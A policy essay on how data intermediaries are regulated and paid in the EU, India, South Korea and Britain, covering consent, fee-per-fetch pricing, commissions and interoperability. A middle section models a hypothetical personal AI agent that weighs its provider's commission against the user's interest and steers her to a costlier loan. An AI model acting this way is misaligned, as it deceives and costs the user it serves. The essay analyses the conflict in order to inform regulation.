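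When it drew up the Act, the European Commission expected a market of 100 to 150 providers, but only 27 had registered by November 2025, according to its staff paper on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The public register lists 33 providers from eight countries, with 22 of them in France or the Netherlands. The names of several, such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate, suggest that they have little to do with helping individuals.

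Providers now have to notify a national authority before they start. The Omnibus would make registration voluntary, but only registered providers could use the EU's label for recognised intermediaries, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. The European Commission's *Digital package* presents this as a saving for smaller firms. The proposal would also abolish the requirement for a separate legal entity, according to SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services*, a software vendor's guide.

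*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the change. It argues that enforceable obligations gave the label its meaning, and that the label may become nominal if registration is optional and less closely tied to them. This seems right for providers that stay outside the scheme, since users would have to notice that the label was missing and know why it mattered. It is less obvious for providers inside the scheme, for whom this depends on the conditions they would still have to meet.

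The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) describes that position as their mandate for talks with the European Parliament. KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. A draft that two of Parliament's committees negotiated in June contains new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), so the final conditions may differ from the Commission's.

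### Whether a neutral company can earn a living

The argument for loosening the rules is that they make it too hard for intermediaries to run a viable business. A draft recital in a 2026 document from the Council of the EU calls the present rules "overly stringent" for providers. The Commission's staff paper reports that half of those who responded at a meeting of its expert board on data found the separate-entity requirement especially burdensome, because it added costs and hindered a viable business model. In a survey for the Commission, providers accepted that neutrality and trust were essential, but complained that they could not enrich the data or analyse it across sectors.

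This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies generally find restrictions on their business burdensome, and the paper gives no comparison with unrestricted intermediaries. The low number of registrations has other plausible causes, several of which the paper mentions. Providers were unsure whether the definition covered them, and few potential customers had heard of such services. Many governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that providers have to register with. The Commission began proceedings against 18 governments in May 2024, and six had still not appointed an authority in November 2025. The forecast of 100 to 150 may also have been too high.

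The providers' complaint about enrichment deserves more sympathy than the one about legal form. An intermediary that could turn six months of the shopkeeper's statements into a single figure for her turnover would not need to send the lender the individual entries. One that may not process the data, or that cannot read it, has to send them all or leave any summarising to the bank. Some of the rules that protect her from the intermediary therefore expose her more to the lender. (A personal agent that reads her statements would face the same trade-off more sharply.)

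Evidence from India lends some support to the worry about earnings. Firms there don't have to use a consent manager. Tsaaro, a privacy consultancy, points out in *Consent Manager Registration Opens* that they may keep collecting consent directly if they can meet the law's requirements on their own. A new consent manager must therefore persuade firms to join before it has many users to offer. Under the Schedule, the Board is meant to check that an applicant's likely business and earning prospects are adequate before registering it. PhonePe announced in 2025 that it would give up its aggregator licence, even though it already had a very large base of payment customers, which most aggregators lack. But a company may drop a sideline for many reasons, so PhonePe's exit does not prove that the business cannot be profitable.

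Separation can also affect who owns the intermediary. If a company may do only one thing, and that thing earns little, it needs an owner willing to cover its losses. The most willing owners will often be those who gain from the flow of data in some other way, such as lenders or vendors of lending software. A rule that bars the intermediary from lending may therefore help to put lenders in charge of it. The ownership of India's aggregators is consistent with this, but it would look much the same if banks and vendors had simply been the first to understand the business. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the aggregators' accounts, particularly the share of their income that comes from their owners' corporate groups.

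## Who pays the intermediary

Until recently, a borrower in India could not easily find out what a lender paid her aggregator for delivering her statements. Each lender negotiated its own deal, sometimes through a technology vendor. The Reserve Bank of India requires aggregators to publish a pricing policy, but the policy need not include a price. OneMoney's *Pricing Policy* mentions "fees per data packet delivered and/or other charges" and allows the company to change them.

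The network moved to a common price list on 1 December 2026, as Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026) reports. Sahamati had planned to start on 1 November but postponed the change because of the festival season and requests for more time, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network's new pricing model rollout postponed by a month* (2026).

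### India's common price list

The lender now gets one bill from the aggregator it works with, which includes fees for the bank that supplied the data, the aggregator and Sahamati. The aggregator keeps its own fee and passes on the other two. Its fee covers the cost of running the service and of newer duties such as two-factor authentication, according to a Sahamati circular quoted in Business Standard's *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (2026).

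The fee applies to each successful fetch from one account. So far Sahamati has set fees only for deposits, which include savings accounts, term deposits and sole proprietors' current accounts. These fees would cover the shopkeeper's business account if she is a sole proprietor. Sahamati is working on fees for other kinds of data. The fee also seems to depend on the period a fetch covers. If so, two years of statements would cost more than one day's update.

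Every lender pays on the same published terms, so an aggregator owned by a bank can't quietly charge the bank's rivals more for the basic service. This addresses one of the conflicts of interest that ownership creates.

No firm in the network may charge customers directly for sharing their data. A lender can still recover the cost through its interest rate or processing fee, in which case its borrowers also pay for the data it fetched on applicants it rejected.

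The change is larger for banks, which previously paid to build and run the systems that send the data and got nothing for it. In its brief for the group that began work on the prices, *Committee on Pricing for Financial Information Providers (FIPs)* (2023), Sahamati warned that requests costing lenders almost nothing had put the banks' core systems "under duress".

A bank now earns a fee for each successful fetch, but only if it meets a minimum success rate for the month. The October circular set the minimum at 80% from 1 December, rising in later months. A bank that succeeds 78% of the time has a strong reason to fix its systems, but one at 40% would have to improve a lot before it earned anything, and may decide that the fee isn't worth the effort.

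The price list gives no share to the technology vendors that have connected many lenders and banks to the network. These vendors, which no financial regulator supervises directly, expect the new model to reduce their margins. One vendor's founder told Business Standard that aggregators with their own technology arms could now offer lenders the same technology for free.

This could bring back some of the favouritism that the common price removes. If aggregators can't compete for lenders on the basic fee, they will presumably compete on the extras, which they may still price themselves. A group that owns both an aggregator and a software business, as Perfios does, could give a favoured lender free software and recover the cost from the aggregator's fees. The EU's rule against linking an intermediary's terms to its other services targets this sort of arrangement.

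### What a fee per fetch rewards

Suppose an aggregator earns a fee p each time it fetches data from one of the shopkeeper's accounts. Her agent has offered the lender a single transfer, but the lender wants a fresh copy every day. The loan-monitoring template in Sahamati's *Fair Use in the AA Ecosystem* (2024) allows at most five fetches a month. The last column of the table assumes the aggregator earns a tenth as much for a short update as for the first, full fetch.

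| What she approves for one account | Fetches in a year | Revenue if every fetch earns p | Revenue if each update earns 0.1p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single transfer | 1 | p | p |
| Five fetches a month | 60 | 60p | 6.9p |
| A fresh copy each day | 365 | 365p | 37.4p |

Even with cheap updates, the lender's proposal would earn the aggregator 37 times as much as hers. Every figure would triple if she shared three accounts instead of one, and the aggregator would earn nothing if she refused.

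The aggregator can't rewrite the request, so it can act on this incentive only through the design of its app and its reminders. Even so, if a more insistent screen raises approvals from 60 to 66 of every 100 users, revenue rises by a tenth. A personal agent paid on the same terms would have far more room to act on the incentive, since it could decide whether to propose a transfer at all.

The fee gives the lender the opposite incentive, because each fetch now costs it money. When requests were almost free, lenders had little reason to limit them. Sahamati (2026) lists a code of conduct that bars securities firms from sending a depository the same request twice in a day if the first one succeeded. Firms would hardly need that rule if the second request cost them much. Since the lender drafts the request, the fee may well reduce how much data is shared.

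The network's traffic should eventually show whether it does. By the end of October 2026 it had handled more than 7 billion data shares on 620 million consents, or about 11 shares per consent. One consent can cover several accounts, so these are not necessarily 11 fetches from the same account. If the ratio for new monitoring consents falls during 2027 while lending does not, the most likely explanation is that lenders had been fetching data they did not need.

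Sahamati's members pay an annual fee of 25,000 to 500,000 rupees, according to its *Benefits & Fees of RE members*, regardless of how much data they move. Under the new fee, Sahamati earns more when more data moves, as do the bank and the aggregator. This makes its position more awkward, because it also maintains the caps on how often lenders may fetch data and would lose some income by tightening them. Sahamati is a non-profit and may not let this influence the caps.

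The shopkeeper had no obvious representative when the industry worked out these prices. The 2023 committee's 17 members were six aggregators, five banks, and various lenders, investment apps and other financial firms and advisers, with no consumer group or borrowers' association. The later committee that settled the model drew its members from data users, data holders and aggregators.

Most aggregators probably earn little from data shares. Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026) reports over 295 million shares a month. If every share were billable and the aggregator earned ten paise (a tenth of a rupee) on each, which is purely an assumption, the industry would earn about 30 million rupees a month. Divided equally among 16 aggregators, that is under 2 million rupees each, or roughly $20,000.

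The head of one aggregator, Saafe, told Business Standard that financial institutions usually work with no more than four or five aggregators and that the top five have most of the business. The other aggregators may have more reason to please one large lender than any number of users. An intermediary that earns so little from carrying data also has a reason to look for other ways to profit from that data.

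### Selling what passes through

India's aggregators may not sell their customers' data. Yodlee's history shows why a regulator might want that ban. Banks and budgeting apps paid Yodlee, an American company, for account-linking software. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Yodlee was also selling records of their users' card transactions to investors and research firms, which used them to estimate how well companies were doing before those companies published their results.

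Yodlee removed names and other direct identifiers, but a pattern of purchases can be as distinctive as a name. In a 2015 study in *Science*, de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people and found that the places and days of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. The study did not use Yodlee's data, so it does not show that anyone identified Yodlee's users. Three members of the US Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company in January 2020.

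An intermediary that earns money by selling users' data has a reason to keep a connection open after the user has lost interest in the service. For example, if someone last opened a budgeting app two years ago, the app has no value to her, but her transactions are still useful to an investor.

Plaid links apps such as Venmo to bank accounts. Users sued it in 2020, alleging that it collected their bank passwords on screens that resembled their banks' login pages, and then took far more transaction history than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, delete some of the data, store less in future and explain its role more clearly. A federal court approved the settlement in 2022.

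The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true, but the case illustrates why an intermediary might be tempted to take more data than it needs, even when the apps pay for the service and nobody sells the data. Once it has access to an account, taking two years of history is little more work than taking the current balance, and the extra data might be useful later.

A data-blind aggregator has little opportunity to do this, but the provider of a personal agent that reads the shopkeeper's statements would have plenty.

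### How a commission changes a recommendation

The provider could also make money without selling any data, because lenders will pay for customers. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent finds two loans for the same amount. Loan A costs her 10,000 rupees in interest and fees, and its lender pays no commission. Loan B costs her 10,600, and its lender pays the provider a commission of 800.

A simple way to model steering is to have the agent rank each loan by its value to the user plus a weight, w, times the commission. As she gets the same money either way, the value of each loan to her is just minus its cost:

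- score of loan A = −10,000
- score of loan B = −10,600 + 800w

The agent picks B when 800w is greater than 600, so w must be above 0.75. A loyal agent has a w of 0, while an agent with a w of 1 gives a rupee for its provider the same weight as a rupee for the user. An agent with a w of 0.8 still gives more weight to the user's money than to its provider's, but it picks B and costs her 600 rupees.

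In general, the agent switches to the worse loan once w exceeds the extra cost divided by the commission. If lender B raised its commission to 2,400 rupees, the agent would switch once w exceeded 0.25. If B cost only 50 rupees more than A and the commission stayed at 800, the threshold would be about 0.06. So an agent with a slight bias will mostly steer users to the worse offer when the two are nearly equal, which is when users are least likely to notice. Each loss is small, but a provider with millions of users could earn a great deal this way.

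A provider can end up with a higher w without anyone choosing it. If the company tests two versions of its agent and keeps whichever brings in more revenue, w will tend to rise, perhaps without anyone asking why that version did better.

Economists see benefits as well as harms in commissions. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who cares about both earning commission and finding customers a suitable product, with sellers competing for the adviser's recommendation. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay more, so commissions can direct customers towards the more efficient seller. This is why capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can sometimes do harm.

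The two loans show how this can happen. Lender B keeps 9,800 rupees after paying the commission, while lender A keeps 10,000. If B makes at least as much profit as A, its costs must be at least 200 rupees lower. Choosing B would then be efficient overall, but the shopkeeper would be 600 rupees worse off, while lender B and the provider shared the gain.

If the provider had to pass the commission on to her, loan B would cost her 9,800 rupees. A loyal agent would recommend it, and she would be better off than with A. The conflict therefore arises because the provider keeps the commission. A rule that made providers pass commissions on to users would remove the conflict without banning commissions, but providers would then need another source of income.

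The effect of commissions also depends on whether customers trust the adviser's motives. In a companion paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani found that commissions can be useful when customers are wary, since they can reward the adviser for learning which product suits each customer. When customers naively assume the advice is unbiased, sellers can exploit them with high prices and high commissions. A user who thinks of her agent as her own is likely to make that assumption.

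### Advice from Indian insurance agents

A field experiment gives some idea of how far commissions can distort advice. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent trained people posing as customers to Indian life-insurance agents. Their scripts varied what they needed, what they believed about the products and whether they had already talked to another seller.

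The main choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole-life insurance, which also builds up savings. In the market studied, a customer could get the same cover and more savings by buying a term policy and putting the remaining money in a bank. But whole-life policies had much higher premiums and commissions.

In an earlier version of the paper, agents recommended the unsuitable, high-commission product in 60% to 80% of visits. Customers who asked about the suitable product did somewhat better, but most still got bad advice. Agents also tended to go along with what customers already believed, even when it was wrong.

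A rule change let the researchers partly test whether the agents' recommendations reflected ignorance about insurance. In July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, which linked insurance to investments. The agents then shifted their recommendations to other policies that also paid high commissions but required no disclosure. Ignorance cannot explain the shift, because the agents' knowledge of insurance had presumably not changed overnight.

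The experiment had no comparison group of advisers who earned a flat fee, so it doesn't show how much of the bad advice was due to commissions. The visitors mostly acted as though they knew little, and real customers may ask harder questions. When a visitor mentioned advice from another seller, the recommendations improved somewhat. This suggests that the shopkeeper could benefit from asking another company's agent for a second opinion.

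Software is much easier to audit in the same way. A tester can show an agent the same two loans thousands of times, with and without the commission. Researchers have begun to run such tests on AI models that can recommend sponsored options.

### South Korea's recommendation business

South Korea lets the company that reads a person's financial data also recommend products to them. Its MyData scheme, which began full operation in January 2022, licenses firms to gather data on a customer's bank accounts, cards, loans and insurance in one app. Apps such as Toss and Banksalad don't charge users for this, but earn fees from lenders and card companies when a user takes up a product shown in the app.

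This arrangement can serve users well. An app with access to the shopkeeper's accounts can show her that she is paying 14% on a loan that another lender would refinance at 11%. But the app also has data on how urgently she needs money and which offers she has accepted before, so it can steer her more effectively than an insurance agent who has just met her.

Korean regulators have tried to deal with this directly. In September 2021 the Financial Services Commission decided that many of the recommendations in such apps counted as brokerage rather than advertising, so the companies had to register as brokers. Online loan-comparison services must also list their results in an order that favours the customer and may not let commissions distort it. In the model, the ranking rule is meant to set w to zero.

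However, a rule about the order of a list doesn't affect which lenders are on it. A service funded by commissions has little reason to include loan A, whose lender pays none. The shopkeeper might see loan B at the top, above two more expensive loans, and an inspector checking the ranking would find nothing wrong. The inspector would have to compare the list with loans available elsewhere to discover the missing 600 rupees.

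Korean law lets data holders charge MyData firms for regular transfers, and holders have done so since 2023. A firm therefore pays to keep a user's accounts up to date even if she buys nothing, and has to recover that cost from users who do buy something.

### Other ways to pay

Lenders do not have to pay each time they fetch data. In Equifax's *Consumer Open Banking* (2026), a price list for British public bodies, the customer pays a set-up fee, an annual fee and a charge per connection. At the lowest volume, each connection costs about £2.28 before tax on a one-year contract and £1.37 on a three-year one. If later refreshes are free, the intermediary gains nothing by encouraging daily ones. But it still earns nothing when a user refuses to connect, and it depends on the goodwill of the companies that want the data.

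Payment by data holders would create the opposite bias. A bank that wanted to keep its customers' records from rivals might willingly pay for an intermediary that was slow or hard to use. OneMoney doesn't currently charge data holders and describes this as a response to market conditions. Banks with bargaining power may instead charge the intermediary. American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* describes one such arrangement. Banks can more plausibly pay for shared infrastructure. The UK's competition authority made the nine largest current-account providers fund the body that wrote the open-banking standards, but did not make them fund the companies that use those standards.

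Public funding would make the intermediary financially independent of both sides of the transaction but dependent on a government budget. India has tried this with its instant-payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). From 2020 merchants paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments, and the government compensated banks and payment companies for part of the cost. For 2024–25 the government set aside about 15 billion rupees, less than half the previous year's figure, although the number of payments kept growing.

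ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, distinguished between making a service cheaper and removing the need for somebody to finance it. Business Today's *Paying for fuel via UPI?* (2026) reports that a new UPI framework sets a fee of 0.4%, up to 300 rupees, on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees. A publicly funded intermediary for personal data could also have its subsidy replaced by fees or other income, and users who had come to rely on it would have to accept the change. Some might also hesitate to let a state-funded body keep the record of every firm they deal with.

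The remaining option is for users to pay. If the shopkeeper pays, the intermediary has less reason to please the lender, but many people can't or won't pay for something that others offer free. For example, the UK banned commissions on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012, and advisers charged their clients fees instead. An evaluation for the regulator two years after the ban found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen. By 2016 an official review had raised concerns that people with small sums to invest could not get advice at a price they would pay.

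A fee based on savings can also give a negotiating agent an incentive to act against the user's interests. Suppose the provider takes 10% of whatever the agent saves the user, and a lender offers to cut the cost of a shopkeeper's loan by 500 rupees in return for eight more months of statements. If the agent accepts, the provider earns 50 rupees, but only the shopkeeper loses privacy. If she would rather keep those months private than save the remaining 450 rupees, the fee encourages the agent to accept a deal she would refuse.

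A flat subscription doesn't reward disclosure in this way, but it does give the provider a reason to let the agent settle early, because each further round of bargaining uses computing time and brings in no extra revenue.

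## How users choose an intermediary and agree to requests

Competition could correct some of these incentives. If the shopkeeper could tell that her intermediary served her badly and could easily switch, an aggregator that pestered its users would lose them. NITI Aayog counted on this when it proposed intermediaries that compete for users, but in practice lenders usually chose the intermediary.

### How lenders came to choose the aggregator

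An aggregator can carry the shopkeeper's statements only if it is connected to both her bank and her lender. Institutions had to arrange each connection separately. B. G. Mahesh, Sahamati's chief executive, told Business Standard that the work involved some legal steps and discouraged large institutions in particular from connecting to every aggregator. With 1,212 data users, 177 data holders and 16 aggregators, a complete network would need more than 22,000 connections. The work of arranging them explains the usual limit of four or five aggregators and the dominance of the top five.

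Suppose the shopkeeper registers with a small aggregator because its app explains requests well, then applies to a lender that works only with five others. She has to register with one of those five or give up sharing her data this way. Customers have often had to register with several aggregators, according to Business Today's *RBI's Account Aggregator interoperability reform* (2026), and Mahesh said there was a high chance applicants would drop out.

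A small aggregator could build the clearest consent screen in India and gain almost nothing from it, because users who liked it couldn't choose to use it with their lender. The lender may have chosen its aggregator for good reasons, such as price and few failed transfers, and a borrower in a hurry wants the transfer to work too. But she would also like to know when a request is unusually broad, and the lender has no reason to pay for that.

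Few borrowers knew enough about account aggregators to object. *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India*, by the financial-inclusion group CGAP, describes a survey of about 2,000 smartphone users between November 2023 and January 2024, in which only 12% recognised aggregators by name or description. CGAP repeated the survey with Sahamati in late 2024. Its *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that 30% of those who had not used an aggregator for a loan had by then heard of them. Among people who had applied for a loan in the previous 18 months, 21% recalled using an aggregator. Others may have used one without noticing, and they can hardly have compared it with its rivals.

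### What interoperability changes

On 7 October 2026 the Reserve Bank of India's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced that aggregators would become interoperable. A customer registered with one aggregator should then be able to share data from any connected bank with any connected lender, even if those institutions work only with other aggregators. The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026) reports Malhotra saying this would fix the fragmentation caused by having about 15 aggregators. If each institution needed only one connection and the aggregators all connected to one another, about 1,500 arrangements would be enough, instead of 22,000.

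The central bank first set a deadline of 31 December. In November its technology company, ReBIT, brought this forward to 1 December, the day the common price list took effect. A source told Business Standard that some aggregators had asked for the change because a gap between the two dates could have benefited larger players (*Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1*, 2026). Presumably they feared that the new fees would go at first to the aggregators lenders already used. Mahesh said the two changes were not linked.

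The new date was mainly a deadline for testing. Mahesh expected participants to finish their acceptance tests by 1 December and roll the feature out afterwards, but the head of Finarkein, a technology company, thought some of the larger banks would need longer. IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions interoperability only as something expected to increase traffic. As of 5 December, there seems to be no public confirmation that customers can use the feature.

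Once interoperability works, the shopkeeper can keep her small aggregator when she changes lenders. That removes an obstacle, but a first-time borrower will probably still encounter aggregators on a lender's application form and register with whichever one the lender offers. Interoperability may make that first registration more valuable to the aggregator, because it can then handle requests for her data from every other lender. Aggregators would therefore have good reason to compete for a place on the form.

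It is also unclear how two aggregators will divide the fee when the lender uses one and the borrower another. If most of it goes to the lender's aggregator, aggregators will still earn little by winning users. If borrowers still give almost none of their consents in 2027 through aggregators that their lender has no direct connection with, lenders are probably still choosing the aggregator.

### What the network's figures count

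The network is large and growing quickly. The participant figures and running totals below come from IANS, and the monthly figures come from Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Data holders | 177 | 30 October 2026 |
| Aggregators | 16 | 30 October 2026 |
| Data users | 1,212 | 30 October 2026 |
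| Consents since launch | 620 million | 30 October 2026 |
| Data shares since launch | More than 7 billion | 30 October 2026 |
| Accounts linked | 338 million | August 2026 |
| New consents in the month | 27.9 million | August 2026 |
| Sets of data delivered in the month | 352 million | August 2026 |

The number of linked accounts rose by 24% between February and August. The Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework* reports that more than 2.88 billion accounts could share data in March, about ten times the number that users had linked.

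These totals don show whether customers studied the terms. To learn anything about choice, one would need to know how many requests customers rejected, how often they left out an account or revoked a consent, and whether those who refused still got their loans. The Department describes registration as fully voluntary. But when CGAP asked borrowers why they had shared their bank statements, using any method, one in five said the lender had required it.

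Some evidence suggests a benefit. Business Standard's *Seamless credit network* (2026) reports a study by Sahamati and the credit bureau CRIF that estimated the network supported 3.82 trillion rupees of loans in the year to March 2026, or 8.4% of retail and small-business lending by value. New borrowers accounted for 28.5% of business loans of 1 million to 2.5 million rupees at lenders that used the network, compared with 8.6% at other lenders. This fits the hope that lenders can use a record of turnover in place of collateral and a credit history.

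The study also found that 0.5% of two-wheeler loans made through the network were more than 90 days overdue, against 5.3% of conventional ones. Better data alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Borrowers with healthy accounts may be more willing to share them, lenders that use the network may be more careful in other ways, and loans from a fast-growing channel may have had less time to become overdue. Sahamati represents the industry, and CRIF's group has its own aggregator. None of the reported figures covers interest rates, so we can't tell from them whether borrowers got better terms in return for their data.

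Evidence is weaker for the network's other main use, in apps that track people's money. About 60 million people use it this way, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). In CGAP's *Personal Financial Management Tools Can Boost Financial Health in India*, 85% of 274 users said that such apps had helped them manage their finances. CGAP surveyed only current users, and people who had stopped using the apps might have answered differently.

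### What customers understand when they approve

Sahamati's *Consent Guidelines* ask for a screen that sets out the terms "without cognitive overload". But in December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of State Bank of India, told an event in Mumbai that "nobody understands the fine print", according to PTI's *SBI MD* (2025). He complained that customers gave a single consent for everything from loans to wealth management, and warned that regulators might impose a ban if the industry did not build better safeguards.

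Two days later, Sahamati welcomed the remarks in its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025), pointed to its code of conduct and promised to discuss more guardrails. It gave no figures on what customers understand and did not address the charge about single consents, which its own code forbids. Either some firms were breaking that rule, or Tewari was describing how the process feels to a customer who taps through several screens at once. The slides for Srikanta's *Fair Use Explained* (2026) show that Sahamati was still explaining "one consent one purpose" to investment firms the following April.

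State Bank of India had a commercial interest in criticising the system. It is the country's largest lender, and at the time banks received no fee for supplying data to their competitors. But Sahamati itself calls the bank one of the network's most active members, so the bank also relied on the system it was criticising.

One of Sahamati's circulars supports Tewari's second point. Before July 2025, consents for monitoring and collecting loans had no fixed maximum duration, and Sahamati (2025) admitted that disproportionately long ones "went unchecked". If borrowers had routinely read the expiry date on the consent screen and refused long consents, Sahamati would have had less need to impose a cap.

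CGAP's surveys measured awareness, willingness and satisfaction, so they do not settle whether users understand the consent process. In the 2024 survey, 85% of those who had shared data through the consent-based process for a loan rated the experience as good or very good, but customers can like a quick process without understanding it. Also, only 3% of the sample, or about 55 people, had used an aggregator for a loan.

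Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents read the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, then took a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. Only 41.7% passed on the first attempt with the best design, which followed the policy with a short slide show. After statistical correction, that design was not significantly better than plain text.

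In the three designs that let parents consent whatever their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed consented. The researchers had shown them the correct answers before they decided, so some may have understood the terms by then and not minded them. The app was also hypothetical, so they risked little by agreeing. Still, the result suggests that a record of consent is weak evidence of understanding, even when people have just been told what they got wrong.

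Australia's Data Standards Body, which writes the technical rules for a national data-sharing scheme, tested whether simpler consent screens would work as well as the existing ones. Its *Consent Review Research Report (Q3 2022, R1-3)* (2023) draws on interviews, surveys and prototypes with 290 people. On a 100-point scale for how informed and comprehensible the consent was, the existing design scored 74 and the simplified one 66. The Body concluded that simplifying would make no meaningful difference, because most of the differences were not statistically significant. That conclusion seems too strong, because all the main scores were lower for the simplified design and a modest sample can miss a real difference.

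The Body's point about control is more persuasive. On the existing screens, people had to actively select each set of data, but the service would not proceed unless they selected every required one, which the Body suggested could be a "false choice". The shopkeeper may face a similar choice when she picks which accounts to include, since a lender can reject an application that leaves one out.

Changing where the terms appear seems to do little to improve users' understanding. In a British experiment on recurring payments, Open Banking (2021) displayed the terms on the permissions screen, in a pop-up or behind a link, and customers understood their rights about equally well in each version. Self-reported familiarity is also an unreliable guide to understanding. In true-or-false questions from a Government of Canada (2023) survey, only 62% of people who said they were familiar with open banking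 knew that it involved consenting to a bank sharing their data.

Some users never see permission requests. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a study of people with limited literacy, found that a relative or other helper often sets up the phone and handles the requests. The main user then takes the helper's word that her data is safe, so a clearer permission screen would help only the helper.

Fatigue from repeated requests is probably not yet the main problem in India's network. The 27.9 million new consents in August represent a rate of about one a year for each linked account, though someone applying to several lenders will see more. Consent managers could raise the number considerably by extending such requests to every sector. Australia requires firms to send reminders every 90 days. Its Data Standards Body found that people valued the reminders but might stop paying attention as they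 received more of them, and it recommended combining them.

People may still care about privacy. In an experiment described in CGAP's *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya*, 52% of low-income participants in Kenya chose the more expensive of two loans because it protected their privacy better. They could compare the loans on price and protection, whereas an Indian consent screen shows the shopkeeper one request, with no cheaper or more private alternative.

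### Agents that come with the phone

A personal agent could make that comparison for her by asking the lender what it would offer if she shared less data. But she may choose her agent no more carefully than she chose her aggregator. A phone, browser or shopping platform could come with an agent already switched on, and she would accept it while trying to do something else. A shopping platform's agent would have an additional conflict of interest, because it would be negotiating with the company that supplied it.

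Defaults of this kind are worth a lot of money. A US court found in 2024 that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021, largely to be the preset search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. A provider that paid on this scale to make its agent the default would have to earn the money back, and commissions from lenders would be an obvious source.

Regulators and courts can weaken a default by banning exclusive deals. The same US court did this in September 2025 for Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app, although it still let Google pay for placement. Regulators can also require a choice screen when someone sets up a device, as the EU's Digital Markets Act already does for browsers and search engines on the largest platforms.

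Choice screens alone may not change much. In a 2025 field experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third then preferred to keep it. Many people had apparently stayed with Google because they had never tried Bing.

That suggests making it easy to try another agent. The shopkeeper should be able to move her instructions, spending limits and record of past refusals to the new agent in a form it can read, and her old agent's authority should end when she leaves. Lenders would also have to deal with whichever agent she picked. Otherwise they could connect to only four or five agents, as they did with aggregators, leaving her few to switch to.

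Such rules work best when users can judge what they are getting. People have a fair idea after two weeks of whether a new search engine finds what they want. With a new agent, the shopkeeper may know by then that it got her a loan quickly, but not that the lender would have accepted six months of statements instead of fourteen. If users reward speed, competition could favour agents that give data away readily. Switching doesn't help if every agent on the list takes commissions, and it can't recover data the old agent has already disclosed.

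A personal agent also changes what the user has to understand. The user might approve the agent once and never see the individual requests, which is much like the single consent for everything that Tewari complains about. Ma and colleagues found that a second look at the terms helped, with 66.4% of those who retook the quiz improving their score. A review and a quiz would be intolerable for each of 27.9 million consents a month, but they seem more reasonable as a one-off step before users let software negotiate for them, provided the questions cover who pays the provider and what the agent may disclose without asking.

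## How firms that hold data are made to release it

Even if the shopkeeper finds a loyal agent and it persuades the lender to accept only six months of statements, her bank still has to send them. The bank might prefer to make her the loan itself, and it can delay without consequence unless someone has set a penalty for doing so.

### India's reciprocity rule

The Reserve Bank of India requires a data holder to share a customer's data once an aggregator presents a valid consent artefact. The holder must build the necessary interfaces and respond in real time. An institution regulated by the Reserve Bank that joins the network as a data user must also join as a data holder if it has any of the listed kinds of financial information.

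Without the reciprocity rule, each bank would want to see other banks' statements and withhold its own. Suppose seeing them is worth v to a bank and releasing its own costs c, including both the computer systems and the customers it loses to rivals. If free to choose, every bank would try to gain v and avoid c, and soon no bank would release statements. Under the rule, a bank can either join, which is worth v − c, or stay out, which is worth nothing.

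So a bank has reason to join if v is greater than c. That condition probably holds for a small bank, which knows little about most of its applicants and has few customers to lose. It is least likely to hold for the largest banks, which already have statements for many of their applicants and whose data everyone else most wants. State Bank of India did join, but the government owns most of it and has promoted the network.

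The rule also has a gap, because the central bank's list of financial information includes deposits but not loans. A lender that takes no deposits may therefore hold nothing on the list, and can collect data without supplying any. This probably helps explain why the network has nearly seven times as many data users as data holders. The omission of loans also means the shopkeeper can't use the network to show a new lender how reliably she repaid her last loan, though a credit bureau may have a summary.

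Banks bore the cost of all this until the common price list began to pay them in December.

### The order to Britain's nine largest banks

Britain first required data sharing from the banks that had the least reason to volunteer it. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older, larger banks did not have to work hard enough for their customers. Its 2017 order required the nine largest current-account providers to adopt a common interface, fund the standards body, and pay for a trustee, whom they could not dismiss, to make sure the work was completed.

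Separate payments legislation extended the duty to every provider of online payment accounts. An authorised third party needs no contract with the bank and pays nothing for basic access. The bank can refuse only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to the Financial Conduct Authority.

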